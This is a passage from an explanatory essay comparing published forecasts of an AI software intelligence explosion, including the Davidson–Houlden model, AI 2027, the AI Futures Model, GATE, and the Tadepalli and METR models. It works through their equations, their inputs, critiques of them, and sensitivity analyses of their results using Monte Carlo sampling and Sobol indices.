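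*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies a stricter limit to science in general. If 90% of scientific labour is routine and the other 10% is a chain of insights that each depend on the last, adding AI agents can make science at most ten times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job that cannot run in parallel limits how fast the whole job can go. The paper uses it to support a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could compress a century of biology into five to ten years, but under a tenfold limit it would take at least ten. The 10% is illustrative, and the limit applies only to adding agents. An AI that thinks faster could also get through the chain of insights faster, as the designers in Solomonoff's example do.

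Even if the tenfold limit is correct, it permits ten years of progress in one. If half of AI research had to happen in order, the limit would be twofold, and more agents alone could not produce a fast takeoff. Whether they could therefore depends on the share of research that must happen in order, which hardly anyone has tried to measure. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. This would separate the limits on parallel work from the growing difficulty of the problem, which historical data mix together.

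### Growth rates outside the data

Chan and colleagues note that past tests of these growth equations involved growth of a few per cent a year. At that pace, an equation can leave out something important and still fit the data. Suppose new technology reaches researchers a year after its invention. In an economy that grows by 2% a year, researchers would work with tools 2% behind the best available, a difference too small to show up in ordinary data. In the 17-month example, software improves about 14-fold in the last three months, roughly the length of one training run. If improvements reached the AI researchers three months late, the number of AI researchers at the end would be about one-fourteenth of the number used in the equation.

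A ceiling on parallel work could go undetected in the same way. The number of researchers in the United States grew 100-fold over seven decades, which left plenty of time to find new ways to organise them. Chan and colleagues estimate that after full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would expand the AI workforce 100-fold within months or years. No historical record covers an expansion that fast, so a λ estimated from slow growth may not apply to it.

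Computer chess offers a partial test at higher speed, but Stockfish still took more than a year to double its efficiency. By the end of the 17-month example, software and the AI workforce are both doubling about every two weeks.

Delays and limits on parallel work would both make progress slower than the equation predicts, but the usual models also omit something that could make it faster. They treat better software only as more researchers of the same ability. Ord points out that AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and would presumably do so whenever that brought faster progress. He therefore regards these models as something of a lower bound, and thinks a model of growing intelligence is still needed.

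## Published forecasts of size and speed

To forecast a takeoff, a modeller has to choose an equation and all of its inputs together. In 2025, three well-informed groups published four takeoff models. The groups knew one another's work and drew on much of the same evidence, but their results range from a modest acceleration to superintelligence within a year of the automation of coding.

### A model with four inputs

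The simplest model is by Davidson and Houlden. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, they ask what happens after an AI company replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The company gets no more chips, so only its software improves. Progress jumps on the first day because there is so much more labour. After that, the time software takes to double in quality changes by this rule:

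next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here r is the returns to research effort, adjusted for fixed computing power, and p measures how much extra AI labour speeds up research. As before, each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1. Davidson and Houlden assume a limit on how good software can get, and each doubling lowers r by the same amount until r reaches zero at the limit and progress stops. They set the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power to 1, so the fixed stock of chips puts no ceiling on research.

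| Input | Low | Median | High | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 | Small surveys, a simple economic model and judgement |
| Returns to research effort, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | Data on computer vision, then five adjustments |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 | Mostly guesswork |
| Effect of extra parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Judgement |

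Davidson and Houlden then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, running the model many times with values drawn at random from these ranges. In 57% of the runs, at least three years of AI progress happened within one year, and in 18% at least ten years did. They round these figures to 60% and 20%, and say that nobody should trust the exact numbers.

A "year of progress" here means a year of AI progress at the recent rate, from better software and more chips combined. Davidson and Houlden assume that software accounts for half of it, so fitting three years of progress into one requires six years' worth of software improvements. For comparison, the first version of ChatGPT came about three years after GPT-2. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates that six years of progress might allow a company to run 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each significantly more capable and thinking four times as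 fast.

Davidson and Houlden put the recent doubling time of software at three months, so an eightfold speed-up cuts the first doubling to 11 days. With all four inputs at their medians, the first year brings a little over four years of AI progress. Doublings get shorter until software is a sixth of the way to its limit. By then r has fallen from 1.2 to 1, and doublings start to get longer.

### Which inputs rest on data

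The best-supported input is r. Davidson and Houlden adjust the estimate for computer vision much as Forethought did, but also lower it to account for the easy discoveries that researchers will make before AI takes over their work, which brings it to 1.2. Their range extends by a factor of three on either side. They spread probability evenly over the logarithm of r, which puts 58% of it above 1 and gives their figure of about 60% for the chance of an initial acceleration. If they had centred a range of the same width on 1, the chance would have been 50%.

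The evidence for the initial speed-up consists mainly of people's guesses. When asked directly how much faster AI would progress with so much extra labour, five AI researchers gave answers that imply a tenfold speed-up in software. When they estimated each source of speed-up separately, their answers implied a 28-fold speed-up. A survey on how much a shortage of computing power would slow researchers down implies a 21-fold speed-up, and a simple economic model gives 15-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8, below all of these, because weaker AI systems will already have made some of the easy improvements.

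The estimate of how far software is from its limits has the weakest support. Davidson and Houlden guess that training the first AI able to do all AI research will take about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime of learning, give or take a factor of 100. They then list ways in which learning could be more efficient than it is in humans. For example, getting more data relative to its size than a brain does might improve an AI's learning efficiency by a factor of 10 to 100,000, and better teaching material might improve it by a factor of 3 to 300. Multiplying all the items gives a further improvement of between 10,000-fold and 100-trillion-fold. They cut the top figure to 10-billion-fold because some items may overlap.

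A reader in the online discussion of the paper asked why these numbers could not be far higher, such as 300 or 3 million instead of 3 to 30 for "fundamental improvements" in the brain's learning algorithm, which the known limits of physics hardly constrain. The reader also complained more broadly that the equations and simulations made the forecast look much better supported than it was.

In reply, one of the paper's authors agreed that this item was especially ungrounded. It came from asking various people to suggest ways to improve on the brain and guess the size of each gain, then having others review the results. The author also accepted that the true uncertainty was much larger than in the simulation, and that a wider range would raise the probability of very dramatic explosions, but argued that this uncertainty was about the world and that a model should carry it through to its results.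 The author added that the limit matters less if r is below 1, since progress would then slow down long before reaching it.

The reader's objection applies more to some results than others. With the other inputs at their medians, moving the limit from 6 to 16 years of progress away raises the first year's progress only from a little over three years' worth to about five. With no limit, software would become infinitely good after 11 months. The 60% figure for three years of progress is therefore fairly insensitive to moderate errors in the limit, but larger gains depend heavily on it. In 40% of the runs, the limit was less than ten years of progress away, so those runs could not have produced ten years of progress whatever the other inputs were. Davidson and Houlden also conclude that 30 years of progress in one won't happen without a major change in how AI works or an extremely distant limit,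 but their simulation could not have produced that much progress because the most distant limit they allowed was 16 years of progress away.

Davidson and Houlden tried a version in which AI takes over research gradually, over five years. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed, at 59%, but the chance of ten years of progress rose from 20% to 32%. They think this is because the gradual version starts earlier, when software is further from its limits and r is higher, so they gave it a median r of 1.7 and a median distance to those limits of 14 years. They presented this version as the more realistic treatment of the easy improvements made before full automation, so by their own reasoning their headline figure of 20% may be low.

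### The AI 2027 takeoff forecast

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) uses a different method that doesn't require a measured r. It estimates how long human researchers would need to reach each milestone without help from AI, then divides that time by how much AI would speed them up. Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote it to support AI 2027, a widely read scenario in which AI automates coding in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year.

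The forecast starts with a superhuman coder, which programs as well as the company's best engineer but is 30 times as fast and runs as many copies. The next stage is an AI that matches the best human researcher in the same way. A superintelligent researcher then exceeds the best human researcher by twice the gap between the company's median researcher and its best one. A superintelligence has a similar lead in every kind of mental work.

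| Step | Years for humans alone | Speed-up from AI, at the start and end of the step | Median time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 4 | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman researcher to superintelligent researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

The human times add up to 118 years, which AI compresses into about one. During each step, the speed-up rises exponentially from its starting value a to its final value b, so a step that would take humans H years takes:

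H × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

For the middle step, this formula gives 19 × (1/25 − 1/250) / ln(10), or about 0.3 years. It gives 0.4 years for the first step, but Kokotajlo and Lifland also assign a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, which lowers the median.

Nobody can observe how long people would take to build a superintelligent researcher without AI's help, so Kokotajlo and Lifland extrapolate from an earlier step. They suppose that about ten years of research at the 2025 level of effort produce an AI as good as the company's median researcher, and that five more years make it as good as the best. That step multiplies total research by 1.5. The gap from there to a superintelligent researcher is twice as large, so total research must grow by 1.5 twice, from 15 years to about 34, which takes 19 more years. If the earlier step took ten years instead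 of five, the same rule would give 60 years instead of 19. With AI, those 60 years of research would take about 11 months, compared with three and a half months in the published forecast.

The speed-ups also depend on judgement. For the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland listed ways abundant programming labour could help, such as catching bugs before an experiment wastes computing power. Their guesses for each effect multiplied to a speed-up of 5.8, and they chose 5. The same method gave 417 for the superhuman researcher, which felt too high, so they preferred two estimates based on surveys, 26 and 24, and settled on 25. They acknowledge that if the method exaggerates the researcher's speed-up, it may exaggerate the coder's too.

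One of those survey-based estimates began with an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, who said that with a tenth of their computing power they would work at 60% of their current speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, reasoning that researchers at leading companies probably depend more on computing power. They then extended the estimate to a thirtieth of the computing power and added guesses about the effects of having more researchers, better researchers and less variety among them.

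Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge wide uncertainty. Their 80% interval for how long humans would need to reach the last milestone runs from 2.4 years to a million years. If the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, their interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. They asked a few professional forecasters about the first two steps, whose combined medians were 0.55 years and one year, compared with 0.3 years for each in the published forecast.

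Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimates of how long the work would take humans imply much higher returns to research than Davidson and Houlden's model, with an r of about 4 in the median case. Kokotajlo and Lifland say the disagreement is mainly about new abilities. Most estimates of r measure how much less computation it takes to match an old system. But some advances let AI do things that older methods could hardly do however much computation they used, much as the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years and still lose to the best chess programs. Davidson and Houlden double r to allow for such gains, which Kokotajlo and Lifland consider too little. Nobody has a good way to measure the right factor. By a rough calculation, Davidson and Houlden give about a 20% chance to an explosion faster than the median forecast in AI 2027.

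### The AI Futures Model

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues replaced this forecast in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model, which has an explicit feedback loop and lets the company's computing power grow. It divides AI research into coding, which covers everything needed to build and run experiments, and research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from their results.

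Lifland explains the reason for this division in *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. A company with unlimited coding labour would still be short of computing power for experiments, and Lifland recalls that in the model such labour makes research only about 15 times as fast. Better research taste makes every experiment more valuable, so it can speed up research for longer. If there is a very fast explosion, Lifland expects it to come mostly from taste.

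Whether taste alone can sustain an acceleration depends on two numbers:

- M is the number of tenfold increases in research effort that better taste brings when software becomes ten times as efficient.
- β is the number of tenfold increases in accumulated research needed to make software ten times as efficient.

If M is 0.5, for example, making software 100 times as efficient improves taste enough to make each experiment worth ten times as much. Progress accelerates if M is greater than β. As in familiar models of research, a growing workforce counteracts the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, but here the workforce grows in skill instead of in numbers.

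The modellers set β so that simulated AI progress since the early 2010s matched what happened. They had no comparable record for M, so they asked people how much better the best researchers' taste is than the median researcher's, and combined the answers with data on how quickly AI has passed through the human range of ability in other fields. Lifland told AXRP that hardly anyone has publicly studied how fast AI's own research taste improves. He regards this as the most important gap in the evidence.

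With Lifland's inputs, taste alone does not sustain an acceleration in the median case, because each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before. Doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations. In the AI 2027 forecast, each doubling took about 30% less time than the one before. The model still gives a 26% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year, and 43% within three years, partly because computing power keeps growing.

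Lifland then used his judgement to raise these figures to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. The adjustment makes a takeoff within three years more likely than not. In the interview he gave a median of two years from automated coding to superintelligence, with a one-in-five chance that it takes more than about ten years.

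Kokotajlo trusted the new model's takeoff forecasts less than its forecasts of when coding would be automated. He thought disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more at that stage than evidence about the value of any input. Better data on M would help someone who accepts the division into coding and taste, but would not show whether the division is right.

### The dispute over AI 2027's dates

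The best-known criticism of AI 2027's calculations is about when the superhuman coder will arrive, which the takeoff forecast assumes to be March 2027. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) estimates that date, and in June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of its equations and code.

The timelines model extends METR's measurements of the length of the tasks that AI can complete. Lifland gave a 45% weight to a version in which this length doubles faster and faster, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, so infinitely many doublings take:

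4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5/0.1 = 45 months

As titotal pointed out, the curve reaches tasks of infinite length after 45 months, whatever task length it starts from. Someone else had changed the starting length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model still gave a median date of 2035 for the superhuman coder.

The task length required of a superhuman coder also hardly affects the forecast. One of AI 2027's forecasters thought such a coder would need to handle tasks that take a person six weeks, while Lifland said ten years. On the accelerating curve, this difference adds less than eight months, even without counting AI speeding up research. If task length always took 4.5 months to double, the difference would add more than two years.

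The original model treated the 10% figure as certain. Lifland later told AXRP that it had been a crude choice that seemed roughly reasonable. To show how weakly the data constrain the curve, titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 measurements. Both matched the past about equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite task length and the other a length of a few months. The choice between these curves changes the forecast by years, unlike the choice between the power law and the A log A equation.

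The critique also found mistakes. When titotal ran the model backwards, it implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022 because of help from AI, although one of the forecasters had put the effect at 3–30%. Lifland and Kokotajlo attributed this to a bug and paid titotal $500. Fixing the bug made Lifland's median date for the superhuman coder about nine months later. That fix, changes prompted by another critic, and some of the team's own changes together moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

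Lifland kept the accelerating curve and came to think it deserved more weight. His main argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which a purely exponential curve never reaches. He also thinks an AI needs few new skills to go from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks, but many to go from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks. Both arguments support some kind of acceleration eventually, but the date depends on when it starts and how strong it is, which neither argument establishes.

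The two sides also disagreed about whether such models are worth having. In titotal's view, people should not base life decisions on a model with so little theoretical or empirical support. Lifland and Kokotajlo answered that people have to make those decisions anyway, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. In the AXRP interview, Lifland accepted that forecasts will depend on the forecaster's intuitions until people agree on a trend to extrapolate.

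Most of the critique does not affect the takeoff forecast. Moving the superhuman coder's arrival from 2027 to 2029 does not change the 118 years that humans would need or the speed-ups by which the forecast divides that figure. The arrival date still matters indirectly, because Lifland expects a late superhuman coder to go with a slow takeoff. If automating coding needs a lot of computing power and research, the later steps probably will too.

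### A model driven by investment

Epoch AI's GATE model treats AI research as part of the whole economy. As AI automates more work, output grows, and investors spend some of the proceeds on chips, chip factories and software research. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, this spending drives software progress in GATE. Better software does not directly add to the research workforce, so the model lacks the feedback loop at the centre of the other three models. By default, GATE also limits software to 10,000 times its current efficiency, whereas an earlier model by Davidson allowed a trillion-fold improvement.

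In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, Greenblatt reviewed the GATE paper and tried the model online. He thought it handled the step from automation to income to new chip factories better than earlier models did, but the takeoff in its 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his own median. He could not tell which inputs caused the difference, and suspected that no setting would reproduce his views. He called some of the assumptions "fatal" because they seemed to him to amount to ignoring AI that works faster or better than people. He spent only about three hours on the review and skipped or skimmed parts of the paper, so he may have missed something.

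A model's 95th percentile covers only the possibilities that its equations and input ranges allow. If Greenblatt is right about GATE, widening its input ranges would not bring its forecast much closer to his. His median is also a judgement, so the gap between the two forecasts doesn't show which is wrong. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that Epoch AI does not claim GATE predicts well near or after full automation, which is the period that they, like Davidson and Houlden, are trying to forecast.

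The forecasts also start and finish at different points. Davidson and Houlden estimate how much progress would occur in a year after AI takes over all AI research, while the AI 2027 and AI Futures models estimate the time from automated coding to superintelligence.

| Model | Key assumptions | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden, August 2025 | Fixed chips; initial speed-up of 2 to 32; r of 0.4 to 3.6; software limits 6 to 16 years of progress away | About 60% for three years of progress in one, and about 20% for ten |
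| AI 2027 takeoff forecast, April 2025 | No increase in training compute; 118 years of human research; speed-ups from 5 to 2,000 | Median of about one year from superhuman coder to superintelligence; 80% interval from three months to more than 70 years |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025, with Lifland's inputs | Growing computing power; acceleration from research taste alone only if M exceeds β | 26% for automated coding to superintelligence within one year, and 43% within three; 30% and 60% after Lifland's adjustments |
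| GATE, 2025 | Investment drives software research; software improves at most 10,000-fold by default | 95th-percentile takeoff much less aggressive than Greenblatt's median |

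## Measuring which assumption drives the result

The AI Futures Model has 33 inputs, so someone who doubts its forecast needs to know which are worth arguing about. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues complain in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) that modellers often confuse uncertainty analysis, which measures how widely a model's results spread, with sensitivity analysis, which identifies which inputs cause the spread.

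Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, did both in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October 2026. The model has only six inputs, so it is convenient for trying each method.

### Two conditions and six inputs

In the usual growth equation, enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The paper therefore divides AI research into many tasks and tracks both capability, which is the share of tasks AI can do at all, and efficiency, which is how much work AI does per unit of computing power on those tasks. It holds the numbers of chips and human researchers fixed.

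A software intelligence explosion requires both kinds of progress to be fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still do hold everything else back. If only capability improves, AI takes over more tasks, but the same amount of AI labour has to cover all of them. Progress keeps accelerating only if both of these ratios are above 1:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort

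capability returns = rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks / [(1 − σ) × growth of research effort]

Here σ measures how easily one research task can replace another. The efficiency returns correspond to r in earlier estimates, but they mainly reflect the cost of running AI, while the earlier estimates used the cost of training it.

Nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks with a record of which ones AI can do. Tadepalli instead infers how fast the human share shrinks from METR's time horizon, by assuming that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. The calculation also depends on how much research work consists of long tasks, which a "tail index" describes. At the index's baseline value, AI takes over about 60% of the remaining human work each time the time horizon doubles. Part of the growth in time horizons came from bigger training runs, so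 the calculation includes only the share due to better software.

| Input | Baseline | Range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | Four estimates of how fast the computing power needed for a fixed result falls |
| Growth of research effort | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | Staff numbers at leading AI companies |
| Growth of the time horizon | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | METR's measurements since 2023 |
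| Software's share of that growth | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | A comparison of software progress with growth in training compute |
| Tail index of task lengths | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | Times people took on METR's tasks and on real programming work |
| σ between tasks | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | Values in other growth models; no direct estimate exists |

The growth rates are continuously compounded, so 0.92 means that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year. With every input at its baseline, the efficiency returns are 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, and the capability returns are:

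(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

Both are above 1, so the baseline produces an explosion. But the baseline tail index depends on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Including tasks of two to four hours would lower it from 1.31 to 0.73.

### Changing one input at a time

The simplest test moves one input at a time to each end of its range and keeps the others at baseline. This test is reassuring about the capability returns, because no single change brings them below 1. Either the lowest tail index or a σ of zero reduces them from 3.5 to 1.4, and the worst values of the other inputs leave them above 2.

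If the tail index and σ are both at their lowest values, the capability returns fall to 0.54 and there is no explosion, which can't be found by changing one input at a time.

*How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* uses geometry to show how little of the input space is covered by changing one input at a time. If three inputs are the sides of a cube and the baseline is at its centre, this method reaches the middle of each face but never a corner, where all three inputs are extreme. All the tested points lie within a sphere that fits inside the cube and takes up about half of it. With ten inputs, according to Saltelli and colleagues, the equivalent sphere fills only 0.25% of the space. With 33 inputs, as in the AI Futures Model, it fills less than a quadrillionth.

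Modellers keep changing one input at a time because it is quick and because any change in the result must come from that input. This method can also expose a very influential assumption. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa, reports that one input to the AI Futures Model can move the arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. This input determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last.

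Kokotajlo tried a similar change in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post that introduced the model. Replacing the accelerating trend in time horizons with an exponential one delayed automated coding by five years, to 2034. When Kokotajlo also used the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months, the date was 2030, so the effect of the curve depends on the assumed doubling time. Kokotajlo also doubted that the other inputs should stay fixed when the curve changes, because a different curve implies a different view of what time horizons measure, and therefore of how long a time horizon an automated coder needs.

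### Drawing every input at once

A Monte Carlo simulation does cover cases where the inputs take extreme values together. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of the six inputs and checked both conditions in each.

| Outcome | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so there is an explosion | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
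| Neither condition holds | 7% |

The efficiency returns have a median of 1.07 and a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The capability returns have a median of about 2 and an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The capability returns are below 1 in about 15% of draws, although no single change to the baseline could bring them that low. The baseline leads to an explosion, but just over half of the draws do not, so a forecaster who looked only at central estimates would be too confident.

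The 49% is the share of draws from ranges chosen to span the published evidence, and Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion. Data this noisy could not support a precise probability even if the model were literally true. Tadepalli has more confidence in the finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, since the efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80% of draws. That comparison does not depend on whether either ratio is above 1, or on the growth of research effort, which divides both.

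A simulation also needs an assumption about which inputs tend to be high or low together. Tadepalli draws the six inputs independently because they come from unrelated data, but the inputs themselves can still be related. If software is improving faster than people think, efficiency growth and software's share of time-horizon growth are probably both higher than their baselines. The AI Futures team assumed that progress in coding and progress in research taste are correlated, which is one reason early automation of coding tends to go with a fast takeoff in its simulations.

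One way to test how much a simulation depends on a prior is to run it again with a different one. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a website that did this for an earlier takeoff model. The website showed results from 10,000 samples, then results with a more aggressive distribution for the computing power needed to automate all tasks. This comparison shows only the effect of the prior that someone chose to change.

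### Sobol indices

Sorting the draws by an input shows how much that input contributes to the spread. Explosions make up 0% of the fifth of Tadepalli's draws with the slowest efficiency growth and 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The input ranges explain both figures. In the slowest fifth, efficiency grows by less than about 0.66 a year, and research effort nearly always grows faster than that. In the fastest fifth, efficiency grows by more than about 1.29 a year, which is above the top of the range for research effort. The efficiency condition therefore always holds there, and only a failure of the capability condition prevents an explosion.

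A Sobol index condenses this kind of comparison into one number:

Sobol index = 1 − (average variance after learning the input / variance before)

For a yes-or-no result with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p). Suppose an explosion happens only if two fair coins both land heads. The probability is 1/4, so the variance is 3/16. If someone learns that the first coin landed tails, an explosion is impossible and the variance is zero. If it landed heads, the probability is 1/2 and the variance is 1/4. The average variance is 1/8, which is a third less than 3/16, so the first coin's index is 1/3.

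The other coin has the same index, so the two indices add up to two-thirds. The remaining third of the variance comes from an interaction, because each coin matters only if the other lands heads. *Parametric Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) describes a second measure, the total index, which includes an input's interactions with the others. Each coin's total index is 2/3, because that much of the variance remains when only the other coin's result is known.

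In Tadepalli's simulation, the growth of efficiency has an index of 0.45, so learning it exactly would remove 45% of the variance in whether an explosion occurs. The growth of research effort has an index of 0.11, and no other input exceeds 0.02. Learning all five inputs other than the growth of efficiency would remove 24% of the variance and leave 76%, so the total index for the growth of efficiency is 0.76.

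An input with a low index can still matter if other inputs become better known. The tail index and σ each score 0.02 because the efficiency condition usually determines the result whatever their values. If better data showed that efficiency was growing very fast, only the capability condition would remain in doubt, and these two inputs would account for most of the remaining uncertainty. The index ranks inputs by which are most worth learning about first, given current uncertainty.

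### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures team published a sensitivity analysis of its own model, which Kwa summarised in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. The date of automated coding depends heavily on how much the growth in time horizons accelerates, and also on the current doubling time and the horizon an automated coder needs. The time from automated coding to superintelligence depends most on how fast AI's research taste improves as its effective computing power grows.

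Six other inputs could stretch that takeoff beyond six and a half years. One is how much faster research would go with unlimited coding labour, which matters mostly because the team is so unsure of it, with a 90% interval of 2 to 201. Another is how much research would slow down with a tenth of the computing power for experiments.

An input can also affect takeoff indirectly. Kwa noticed that takeoff lengthened from 2.7 years to more than four when time-horizon doublings stopped getting easier, although time horizons are supposed to matter only before coding is automated. A member of the team suspected this was because takeoff started later, when computing power was growing more slowly. To check, they delayed automated coding to around the start of 2040, once by making doublings harder and once by lengthening the current doubling time. Takeoff lasted four years and two months both times.

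Tadepalli's analysis suggests measuring the cost of running AI next, while the AI Futures analysis suggests measuring research taste. Much of this difference comes from the models' equations. In the AI Futures Model, better taste makes every experiment more valuable. In Tadepalli's model, an AI that chooses research directions better than any person is only more efficient at that one task, so the model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman taste, as the paper acknowledges.

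### Changing the equations

Sampling within one model cannot test its equations. That requires building another model and comparing the results. Kwa did this in about 15 hours by replacing the AI Futures Model with one that has eight inputs. In METR's version, AI does a growing share of research but never all of it, people do the rest, and AI's share never slows the research. The model leaves out time horizons and research taste.

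This model's median date for 99% automation of AI research is 2032. That is close to when the AI Futures team expected automated coding, an easier milestone (2030 for Kokotajlo and 2032 for Lifland). Kwa concludes that the original model's results are fairly robust to simplification. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both models use Jones's equation for software progress and Kwa took many of the input values from other forecasting models.

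In METR's own sensitivity analysis, the forecast date depends most on how quickly ideas get harder to find and on how much automation each gain in capability brings. The relative importance of labour and computing power makes little difference, because both grow quickly in the model.

That result does not apply to a software intelligence explosion, in which computing power stays fixed. METR's equations alone do not rule out faster-than-exponential growth when neither staff nor computing power grows that way, although METR describes it as impossible in its model. With both fixed, progress would accelerate if the exponent on labour multiplied by the speed of automation were greater than β. But even at the most favourable ends of METR's ranges, this product is about 0.23 (0.35 × 0.67) and β is 0.3, so the condition is not met.

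| Analysis | Result studied | Most influential inputs | Runs in which software progress accelerates by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Whether an explosion occurs | Growth of efficiency, then growth of research effort | 49% |
| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* | Time from automated coding to superintelligence | Improvement in research taste | 38%, from taste alone, with Lifland's inputs |
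| METR | Date of 99% automation | β and the speed of automation | None, given the ranges |

The capability condition in Tadepalli's model has almost the same form as the condition for acceleration in METR's model, but it holds in 85% of Tadepalli's draws and can never hold in METR's model. This is in large part because METR gives labour only 12–35% of the weight in research and computing power the rest, whereas Tadepalli's model has no separate role for experiments.

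### Ranges as priors

A Monte Carlo simulation draws from ranges that someone has to choose. Tadepalli's estimate of efficiency growth combines four figures. The decline in the cost of running open models (1.17 a year) gets half the weight. Language-model training (0.99), computer vision (0.92) and a set of improvements that work equally well at any scale (0.09) get a sixth each.

Other weights would be easy to defend. If all four figures counted equally, the share of draws with an explosion would fall from 49% to about 37%. Without the lowest figure, it would rise to about 60%. Whether the evidence makes an explosion more likely than not therefore depends on how much someone trusts each source. How the figures are combined matters less. Sampling from each source separately, in proportion to its weight, would leave the share at about 50%.

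The ranking of inputs also depends on the range the modeller chooses for each one, because a Sobol index reflects the modeller's uncertainty. If the range for efficiency growth were half as wide on a logarithmic scale, its index would fall from 0.45 to about 0.25. The growth of research effort would then have the highest index, at nearly 0.3, even though the equations and the facts about AI research would be the same.

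Saltelli and colleagues warn that modellers may be tempted to adjust their input ranges, since honest ranges can produce an inconveniently wide result. They recommend checking whether anyone has inflated or deflated the ranges. Tadepalli's paper shows no sign of this. Tadepalli explains each choice and describes each piece of data as weak on its own. For example, the paper divides efficiency growth measured partly over 2024 and 2025 by staff growth measured since late 2022.

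A range also accounts only for the errors its author considered. Tadepalli calculates the efficiency returns by dividing one growth rate by another, a method that made the returns in computer chess look almost three times as high as they were. An error of that size would reduce the central estimate from 1.07 to about 0.4, and the simulation does not account for it.

### Missing inputs

An input left out of a model has a Sobol index of zero, however important it is in reality. In the coin example, suppose an explosion also requires a third coin to land heads, but the modeller doesn't know this. The model then gives a probability of 1/4 instead of the true 1/8, and running more draws would not correct the error.

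Tadepalli's model leaves out computing power for experiments, which the paper calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. If computing power has two-thirds of the weight in research, as Ho and Whitfill estimate for OpenAI, efficiency returns have to exceed 3 before progress accelerates on a fixed stock of chips. Few of Tadepalli's draws have returns that high, so the share with an explosion would fall from 49% to under 1%. It would fall less if better software also reduced the computing power that experiments need, as Forethought expects.

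The AI Futures team has already made a correction of this kind to its AI 2027 timelines model, which counted only labour as an input to software progress. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that adding computing power for experiments delayed the expected arrival of a superhuman coder by about a year.

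## What measurements inside AI companies can settle

Outsiders have to guess how much computing power AI companies use for experiments, how much of the research AI already does, and how fast unreleased models are improving. In November 2026 METR estimated from internal data that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. Both people who expect a fast takeoff and people who expect progress to stall could have predicted this speedup.

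### Why a doubled pace is weak evidence

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues compare the combined feedback of all the loops through which AI improves AI with a threshold. For a single loop through research labour, the growth equation gives:

combined feedback = c × (1 − α) × r

Here c measures how much extra research labour better software supplies, α is the weight of computing power in research, 1 − α is the weight of labour, and r is the returns to research effort. If the numbers of chips and human staff are fixed, progress accelerates only if the product c(1 − α)r is above 1.

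Feedback below 1 still speeds up progress while a company keeps adding chips and staff. If it adds them at a constant rate, growth eventually settles at:

pace with feedback = pace without feedback / (1 − combined feedback)

A feedback of 0.5 permanently doubles the pace of progress, although progress would still slow down if the company stopped buying chips and hiring. A feedback above 1 also doubles the pace, but the pace then becomes much faster.

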